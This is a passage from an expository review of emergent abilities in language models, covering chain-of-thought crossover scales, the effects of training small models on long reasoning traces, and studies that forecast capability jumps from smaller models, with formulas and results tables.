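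These scores are not enough to locate a new crossover scale, because that would also require a score for the same model answering directly, and the headline results are for models trained to write out their reasoning. The scores do show that models near 10^22 FLOPs can now solve much harder problems than the ones every model of that scale failed to solve in 2022.

Some researchers still look for thresholds in parameter count. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) tested 23 open models with chain-of-thought prompts and found that the size at which models began to succeed depended on the kind of logic. The threshold was between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters for disjunction elimination (reaching a conclusion by showing that it follows from each of several possibilities) and between 1.5 and 1.6 billion for proof by contradiction. Having about 7% more parameters is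 unlikely to create an ability by itself, so differences in training probably matter more at the second threshold.

### When long reasoning hurts small models

Small models that can use worked steps may still do badly with very long solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. One version of each model learned from concise solutions and another from long ones that included reflection and second thoughts. Two 32-billion-parameter models wrote the solutions. Each fine-tuned model's score is its average over five mathematics tests.

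| Student model | Trained on short solutions (%) | Trained on long solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 |

All the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better after training on short solutions, and all the larger ones did better after training on long solutions. This resembles the crossover of 2022, but here both kinds of solution write out the reasoning instead of giving a direct answer. Qwen2.5 3B solved 80% of GSM8K after training on long solutions and 82% after training on short ones, so it could reason in steps either way.

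The differences near the boundary are also fragile, because the average gives the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME the same weight as each of the other tests. Qwen2.5 3B solved three of these problems after training on short solutions and one after training on long solutions. That difference of two problems accounts for over 40% of the gap between its averages. The larger gaps at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters are more convincing.

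If the smaller Qwen2.5 models saw the same 18 trillion tokens as the 14B version, the 3B model took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs to train and the 7B model about 7.6 × 10^23. This second crossover would occur at more training compute than the one on GSM8K in 2022. A model can therefore have more than enough training compute to use short chains of reasoning and still be harmed by long ones.

Part of the harm again comes from models failing to finish. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that more than 60% of the wrong responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on long solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, came from repetition. Wei, Wang and colleagues had seen repetition in small models three years earlier. Long solutions can also reach a model's output limit before they get to an answer.

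More training can reduce the damage. In *Through the Valley* (2025), the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 1B fell to about a quarter of its original level after training on 8,000 long solutions, and its responses became much longer. All the models tested improved when they trained on more of these solutions, but the larger ones recovered faster and more fully. The paper suggests that models first copy the surface style of long reasoning and only later learn to use it. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the words whose probabilities changed most in their own models were stylistic ones such as "wait" and "but".

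Training Qwen2.5 3B on one long solution for every four short ones raised its average to 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone. Training on long solutions also hurt a small model already specialised in mathematics less than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that limited mathematical knowledge holds small models back. These results make a fixed lower limit on size less plausible, at least for models of a billion parameters or more.

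### Once models reason without being asked

Many current models write out their reasoning by default, so researchers have to suppress it to get a direct answer. A low direct score may only mean that this way of answering was rare in the model's training. The Wharton researchers often found negligible gains from adding a request for step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that this test is not very informative either. The crossover scale is therefore hard to define for these models.

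One alternative is to compare models trained to reason with models trained to answer briefly. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) did this by testing 16 open models on chains of up to 128 simple deductions. Each step has the form "if A then B", with random symbols in place of A and B. Most models, including small ones of both types, handled even the longest chains. Accuracy fell only in some of the models trained to reason, and mainly at 128 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 70% (95% confidence interval 48% to 86%), and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 85%.

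The interval is wide and the models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that training a model to reason harms it on easy chains. The small models' success matters more, because it shows that small models can evidently learn to carry symbols through a long procedure. A model that completes 70% of 128-step chains gets about 99.7% of the steps right if its errors are independent, whereas in 2022 LaMDA 8B couldn't reliably follow two coin flips. However, these chains don't test whether a model understands a word problem, and misunderstanding the problem was the most common source of PaLM 62B's errors.

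### Whether it is all in-context learning

Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that the supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in the prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of Hindu mythology, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words.

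Models trained to follow instructions often succeed without examples, which seems to contradict this. Lu and colleagues answer that instruction tuning probably teaches a model to use in-context learning implicitly, so that an instruction can take the place of examples.

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models based on Llama 2 and Mistral. They compared each one's performance with that of its original model, which was given examples in its prompt. The two were significantly correlated across tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model are limited by what they learned in pre-training, though they don't claim that the models merely recall their training text. The result fits the finding in *MobileLLM-R2* that further training depends on what a model can already do. But the same correlation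 would appear if some tasks were easier for every model, so it can't establish that instruction tuning works through in-context learning.

Berti and colleagues reply that newer models cast doubt on Lu and colleagues' conclusions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 96.4% on GSM8K. Such scores make it hard to argue that language models can't solve reasoning problems, but they don't show where the ability comes from, because these models were also trained extensively after pre-training.

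In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík rejects the distinction between in-context learning and a model's other abilities. He argues that examples, instructions and questions are all just patterns of input to the network's neurons, so nothing inside the model separates in-context learning from the rest, and the whole network produces whatever the model does with them. This is a good reason not to treat in-context learning as something outside the model. The experiment is still useful, though, because a model that needs examples is less capable in practice than one that doesn't.

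Lu and colleagues' argument also doesn't explain why larger models were better at in-context learning. Chain-of-thought prompting is a form of in-context learning, because the examples show the model how to set out its steps. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues themselves write that a base model can generalise from examples only if it is large enough. GPT-3 350M almost never answered yes or no, even though its prompt contained examples of such answers.

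## Can a jump be forecast from smaller models?

How well a jump can be forecast from smaller models depends on which of the four explanations is correct. If ability improves gradually and only the metric jumps, a model that scores zero may still be getting closer to the right answers, and a finer metric should make the jump predictable. If the ability is absent below a critical scale, no measurement of smaller models will help. If the ability appears at a threshold in pre-training loss, a developer could predict which future models will cross it, but only once the threshold is known. If the jump depends on chance during training, the best possible forecast is the share of runs that will succeed.

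Forecasting alone can't settle whether the change is sudden or gradual. A forecast can fail because the scores are noisy, and a successful one doesn't prove that the underlying change was gradual. For example, an engineer can use the rising temperature of a pan of water to predict when it will boil, even though boiling is a sudden change.

Developers and governments could both use forecasts of new abilities. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, list deception, biological risks and malicious software agents among the abilities that policymakers would need time to prepare for. A forecast would let a developer build safeguards before training the model, or decide not to train it, rather than discover the ability by testing the finished model. Schaeffer and colleagues add that governments could use forecasts to make decisions about safety,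 regulation and taxation.

Many published forecasts are weaker tests than a true forecast, in which researchers fix the prediction before anyone knows the larger model's score. More often, they already have that score and leave it out when they fit the curve. This is still a useful test, but they can adjust the method until the prediction matches the score. A curve fitted to all the scores, including the largest model's, doesn't test forecasting at all.

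### Sampling until the first success

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the usual right-or-wrong scoring and measured small models more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same question over and over, with some randomness in its answers, until it has passed r times. The estimated pass rate is

PU = r / K

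where K is the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most about 100,000 attempts. PassUntil can pick up rates near 10^−5, far too low to show reliably in a single attempt at each GSM8K problem.

To extrapolate these rates, they used much the same formula as the mirage paper did for exact match, with N for the number of parameters and positive constants c and α:

PU = e^(−c × N^(−α))

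and taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

log(−log PU) = log c − α × log N

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters passes once in 10,000 attempts and one with a billion parameters passes once in 100. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| Parameters | Pass rate | −ln(pass rate) | ln(−ln(pass rate)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.01% | 9.21 | 2.22 |
| 1 billion | 1% | 4.61 | 1.53 |
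| 10 billion | 10% | 2.30 | 0.83 |
| 100 billion | 32% | 1.15 | 0.14 |

The last column falls by 0.69 at each step, so the values for two small models are enough to predict the rest. On an ordinary test, the first model would probably score zero and the second close to zero.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rates of one with 2.4 billion. They fitted one line to the average pass rate on a whole test, and also fitted a separate curve to each question. For the separate curves, they used the loss on the correct answer to estimate pass rates on questions too hard to give usable ones.

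| Test | Measured (%) | One line per test (%) | One curve per question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs), first series | 5.990 | 6.550 | 5.987 |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279 | 5.191 | 4.402 |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the prediction was off by 0.05% of the measured value. The same method missed by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19% in the other rows, so some of the accuracy in the first row was probably luck. The largest error was on Emoji Movie, where a model names a film from a string of emoji. This test is a common example of an emergent ability and the only one of these tests that used chain-of-thought prompting.

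According to the abstract, the team predicted the code result before training the larger model, which would make it a true forecast, but over a short range. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 2.4-billion-parameter model took about 6.9 × 10^20 FLOPs to train, only 2.6 times as much as the largest model used to make the prediction, and it still failed more than nine in ten problems on every test. PassUntil predicted the low end of the curve well, where ordinary tests show almost nothing, but the study didn't follow any test through a jump.

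The estimate r/K is also biased upward, most of all for weak models. If the true pass rate is p and r is 1, the average of 1/K is roughly p × ln(1/p). This is 11.5 times too high when p is 10^−5 and about 4.6 times too high when p is 1%, so the estimate understates the relative increase between them. With r set to 2, the estimate is at most about twice the true rate. The predicted and measured scores should share the bias, so their agreement is still some evidence that the forecast works.

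PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests. Random guessing among four options succeeds after four attempts on average, which hides any small improvement.

### Tasks that speed up

Hu and colleagues tested the same kind of models on eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, which a model has to pick up from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the curve of log(−log PU) bent downwards instead of staying straight, so pass rates grew increasingly faster than the law predicts. A line fitted to the smaller models would have underestimated the pass rates of the larger ones. On the other three, the smallest models never passed, even in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape.

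Errors that compound over several steps can't produce this acceleration if each step follows the law. For a task with several steps, the negative logarithms of the pass rates add up:

−log PU = c₁ × N^(−α₁) + c₂ × N^(−α₂) + …

As models grow, the terms for the quickly improving steps shrink until the slowest step accounts for most of the sum, so progress on the whole task slows relative to the law. Compounding can make exact match look sudden on an ordinary graph, but the curve stays predictable, so the metric explanation does not account for the five tasks that sped up.

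The paper suggests that a network may contain several circuits, or groups of connected parts, that can each solve the task. If the best circuit determines the pass rate, a circuit that starts out worse but improves faster will eventually take over, and the curve will bend when it does. A formula that assumes two circuits fitted the data better than a straight line, but it has twice as many adjustable numbers, each task had only 20 questions, and the researchers fitted it after they had all the scores. They describe their check of the idea as superficial and say they are still far from predicting performance on such tasks. They also warn that a forecast from small models could fail badly if a stronger, unknown circuit took over at a larger scale.

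### Moving the jump with fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues found a way to bring the jump within reach of small models. They describe a score as flat until pre-training loss L falls to a turning point E, and rising in a straight line from there:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score on the flat stretch and A is the slope after it. When they fine-tuned models on examples of a task, the turning point moved to a higher loss, so weaker models began to succeed. More examples moved it further. They fitted this shift with what they call an emergence law, in which D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants:

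E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They predict the turning point without fine-tuning by setting D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.8, the turning point would be at a loss of 2.21 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples and 2.11 after fine-tuning on 500. For a prompt with 5 examples, the law would predict a turning point at 1.88, even if none of the small models had reached a loss that low.

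Du and colleagues could not locate a loss threshold in advance. Fine-tuning offers a way to do so, because it produces a series of observable thresholds in place of a single hidden one.

The experiments used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four tests, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed near chance throughout training, while the two larger models eventually rose above it. The law, fitted only to the smallest model, predicted all four turning points to within 0.1 of the true loss. The team then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a prediction could succeed.

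| Test | Compute at the jump, relative to the compute needed to predict it |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CSQA (commonsense questions) | 1.9 times |

For MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs were enough to predict a rise that first appeared at about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs. That rise falls within the compute gap where the 2022 MMLU scores rose above chance, so the jump was at least partly predictable from smaller models.

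However, a tolerance of 0.1 is loose. By the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, it is roughly the difference in loss between models with 3 and 13 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, and the larger model takes 4.3 times as much compute to train. A prediction at the edge of the tolerance could therefore be off by about as much as the longest lead in the table. This comparison is rough, and the predictions that used all the checkpoints were well within the tolerance.

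The GSM8K result has two further weaknesses. One prediction failed between two that succeeded. Three of the checkpoints used in the full fit were also slightly past the true turning point, although they scored below 3%, and always giving the most common answer from the training problems scores 2.6%. (Predictions made without those checkpoints also succeeded.)

These were all held-out tests rather than forecasts, because the larger models' scores already existed and the team compared several versions of the formula on the same four tests. The paper makes one true forecast, on a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 solved 0.04% of these problems with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.16% with 70 billion. From fine-tuned versions of these models, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range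 of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this prediction would require a larger Llama 2 trained on the same data.

It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the turning point. It might speed up a change inside the network, which could be consistent with the critical-scale theory. Or it might only bring out an ability the network already has, which would mean that the flat scores failed to reflect that ability.

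### How wrong options weaken the link with compute

Multiple-choice tests cause a separate problem, because the score also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two scoring steps weaken the link between compute and the probability of the correct option. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options weakens the link most, and checking whether the correct option is the most probable one weakens it further.

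The table shows three invented models answering one question with four options. The probabilities are small because a model can continue the text in many ways besides the listed options.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of the most likely wrong option | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
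| Correct option's share of the total | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Answer | right | wrong | right |

The probability of the correct option doubles at each step, so its loss falls by 0.69 each time, but the answer still changes from right to wrong and back to right.

A larger test doesn't necessarily average this away. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change whether a question is answered correctly only if one of them is nearly as probable as the correct option. In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude among questions with the same probability for the correct one. The probabilities of right and wrong options also both tended to rise with compute, probably because larger models are better at recognising what an answer should look like.

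The paper suggests fitting a separate curve to every wrong answer choice on every question, but it doesn't test whether such curves would extrapolate. Its analysis helps explain why MMLU is hard to forecast, but doesn't apply to GSM8K, which has no answer choices.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Developers often forecast a model's test score in two steps, predicting loss from compute and then the score from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked the second step on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to fit.

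Small changes in method could also change the result. Models trained on C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4, but C4 looked much better when they measured loss on computer code. CSQA scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues sorted existing curves by shape and did not make forecasts, so 39% isn't a forecasting success rate, but it does suggest that developers shouldn't assume a new task will follow a simple curve.

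Later studies report smaller errors, using different methods. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits scores directly to compute, without using the loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well models predicted each token of expert-written solutions, for example how often the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the records of many training runs to predict how a new run would continue.

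Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how high a model can score after further training, given its pre-training compute. They used thousands of models to estimate the score that 98% of models stay below at each level of compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, returned to the first formula and tested how well pre-training loss can be predicted from very small models.

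| Study | What it predicts | Fitted on | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* | test accuracy | 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs | up to 6.7 times more compute | under 3 points on average |
| Patel and colleagues | accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests | first 80,000 steps of one run | step 1.4 million, about 18 times further | 2.4 points on average (5.9 using loss, 5.5 using compute) |
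| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | accuracy on 66 tasks | first 20% of each new run | the remaining 80% | 2.0 points on average (3.6 for a standard formula) |
| Zhang and colleagues | the score that 98% of models stay below | models from one period | models from the next period, at similar compute | actual share within 2 points of 98% on four of six tests |
| *Small-Scale Experiments* | pre-training loss | 4 to 34 million parameters | up to 268 million parameters | reliable for about one order of magnitude |

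All five are held-out tests on models that already existed, and none is a good test of forecasting a jump. The largest test models in the first study were trained with about 4 × 10^22 FLOPs, which is past the scale where several abilities emerged in 2022. But the study left out every score less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too variable. The fit therefore included only models that had started to succeed, and it predicted how an existing ability would grow.

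Patel and colleagues worked within a single training run of one 7-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, their method was off by 0.1 points, while a prediction from loss was off by 3.6. But on an easy set of science questions, their method was off by 4.9 points and the prediction from loss by only 0.1. On six hard reasoning tests, including competition mathematics, the model got better at predicting the expert's tokens along a smooth curve, but they didn't use this to forecast accuracy. The measure is promising for models that can't solve a problem yet, since a model may predict the expert's tokens well long before it can write a solution itself.

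The learned forecaster did well on models it had not seen, including some with up to 12 billion parameters, although its training data came from models with at most 1 billion. The standard formula had an advantage in the comparison because it was given the true future loss. The forecaster's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the later scores, so its stated uncertainty was about right. But a low average error is easier to achieve when most scores change slowly. If a score stays at chance for a whole run, predicting no change is nearly perfect, so a forecaster could miss a few rare jumps and still have a low average error.

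Zhang and colleagues used earlier models to predict the performance of later ones, and limited their predictions to the range of compute they had already seen. Their boundaries held up well for tests of knowledge and general reasoning. On the hardest level of the mathematics test MATH, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than expected, and the boundary kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that models based on 10^24 FLOPs of pre-training can reach about 54% on that level. A threshold in FLOPs for mathematics can therefore go out of date within months as developers improve training after pre-training.

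"Small-Scale Experiments" shows that even predicting loss, the most reliable step in the forecast, depends on careful tuning. The researchers found no usable law for loss with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, but found an accurate one with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so a poorly tuned small model can look like evidence of a jump. When the researchers extrapolated much further, separate estimates of the lowest loss that models could ever reach varied widely, with 128 runs at each size. That error would carry over into a forecast of scores from loss.

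### Predicting a sudden change within one run

The strictest true forecasts come from much smaller networks and predict when during training an ability will appear, rather than at what scale. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction heads, which copy earlier text with the help of a previous-token head. In 30 runs that differed only in random seed, the previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before the copying ability appeared, or about 15% of the run.

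Howe turned this into a rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the first head, and published the rule before training new networks. The prediction was right in all 10 runs with wider networks and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the jump had already begun.

The study also tested for false alarms, which most work on forecasting ignores. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without copying, and trained ten networks that couldn't develop the copying ability. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required that copying had already begun to improve slightly.

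These results show that a sudden change can be predictable in individual runs, even when chance affects its timing. But the method requires knowing in advance which internal part of the model develops first. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities with known precursors. Solving word problems probably depends on many parts at once.

### Hints and the jump on GSM8K

In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues published the forecast most relevant to the disputed range in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They made a test easier by giving models part of the solution. They showed the beginning of a worked solution, showed all of it with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. They could vary the amount of help, H, starting from zero.

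A test of this on GSM8K used Delphi, a family of open models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. Without hints, scores stayed close to zero up to about 10^22 FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. Small models that had all scored close to zero now had different scores, which generally rose with training compute.

The team fitted one formula to compute and hints together. In slightly different notation, it is

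accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

where C is the power of ten of the training compute. F is the flat level at the bottom, A is the ceiling, B is the lower end of the S-shaped curve, and the three β values are fitted constants. Hints and compute appear in the same sum, so a given amount of help is worth a fixed factor of compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, for example, a hint level of 0.5 would be worth 1.5 powers of ten, or about 32 times as much compute. To predict a score on the original test, the researchers set H to zero.

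A forecast based only on models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs and hints from a stronger model came within 3 points of the 10^23-FLOP model's actual score of 25.9%. A standard formula fitted to the same models without hints predicted a score 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs reduced that error only to 12 points. Across several model families, on GSM8K and two harder tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

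This is the best evidence so far that small models contain information about a later jump. The forecast covers a thousandfold increase in compute, including the whole range from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOPs. The result counts against the strong version of the critical-scale theory, in which nothing measurable in small models predicts the ability. It fits the metric explanation better, although the hints changed the task and the scoring was still right-or-wrong.

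This was a held-out test, since the largest Delphi model already existed. There was only one run at 10^23 FLOPs, so nobody knows how much its score would vary with the random seed. The main comparison left out combinations of models and tests on which every model scored zero, so it provides little evidence about false alarms, where the formula predicts a jump that never comes. The method also requires worked solutions, and the most accurate forecast needed a model that was already good at the task. For a hazardous ability that no model has yet, a developer would need experts to write the solutions, and those solutions could themselves be dangerous.

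Forecasting the crossover for chain-of-thought prompting would be harder still, because it requires two predictions, one for direct answers and one for written steps. The GSM8K differences on either side of LaMDA's crossover, 1.6 and 2.5 points, are smaller than the 3-point margin of the Delphi forecast, so even two predictions that accurate might not show which side of the crossover a model would fall on.
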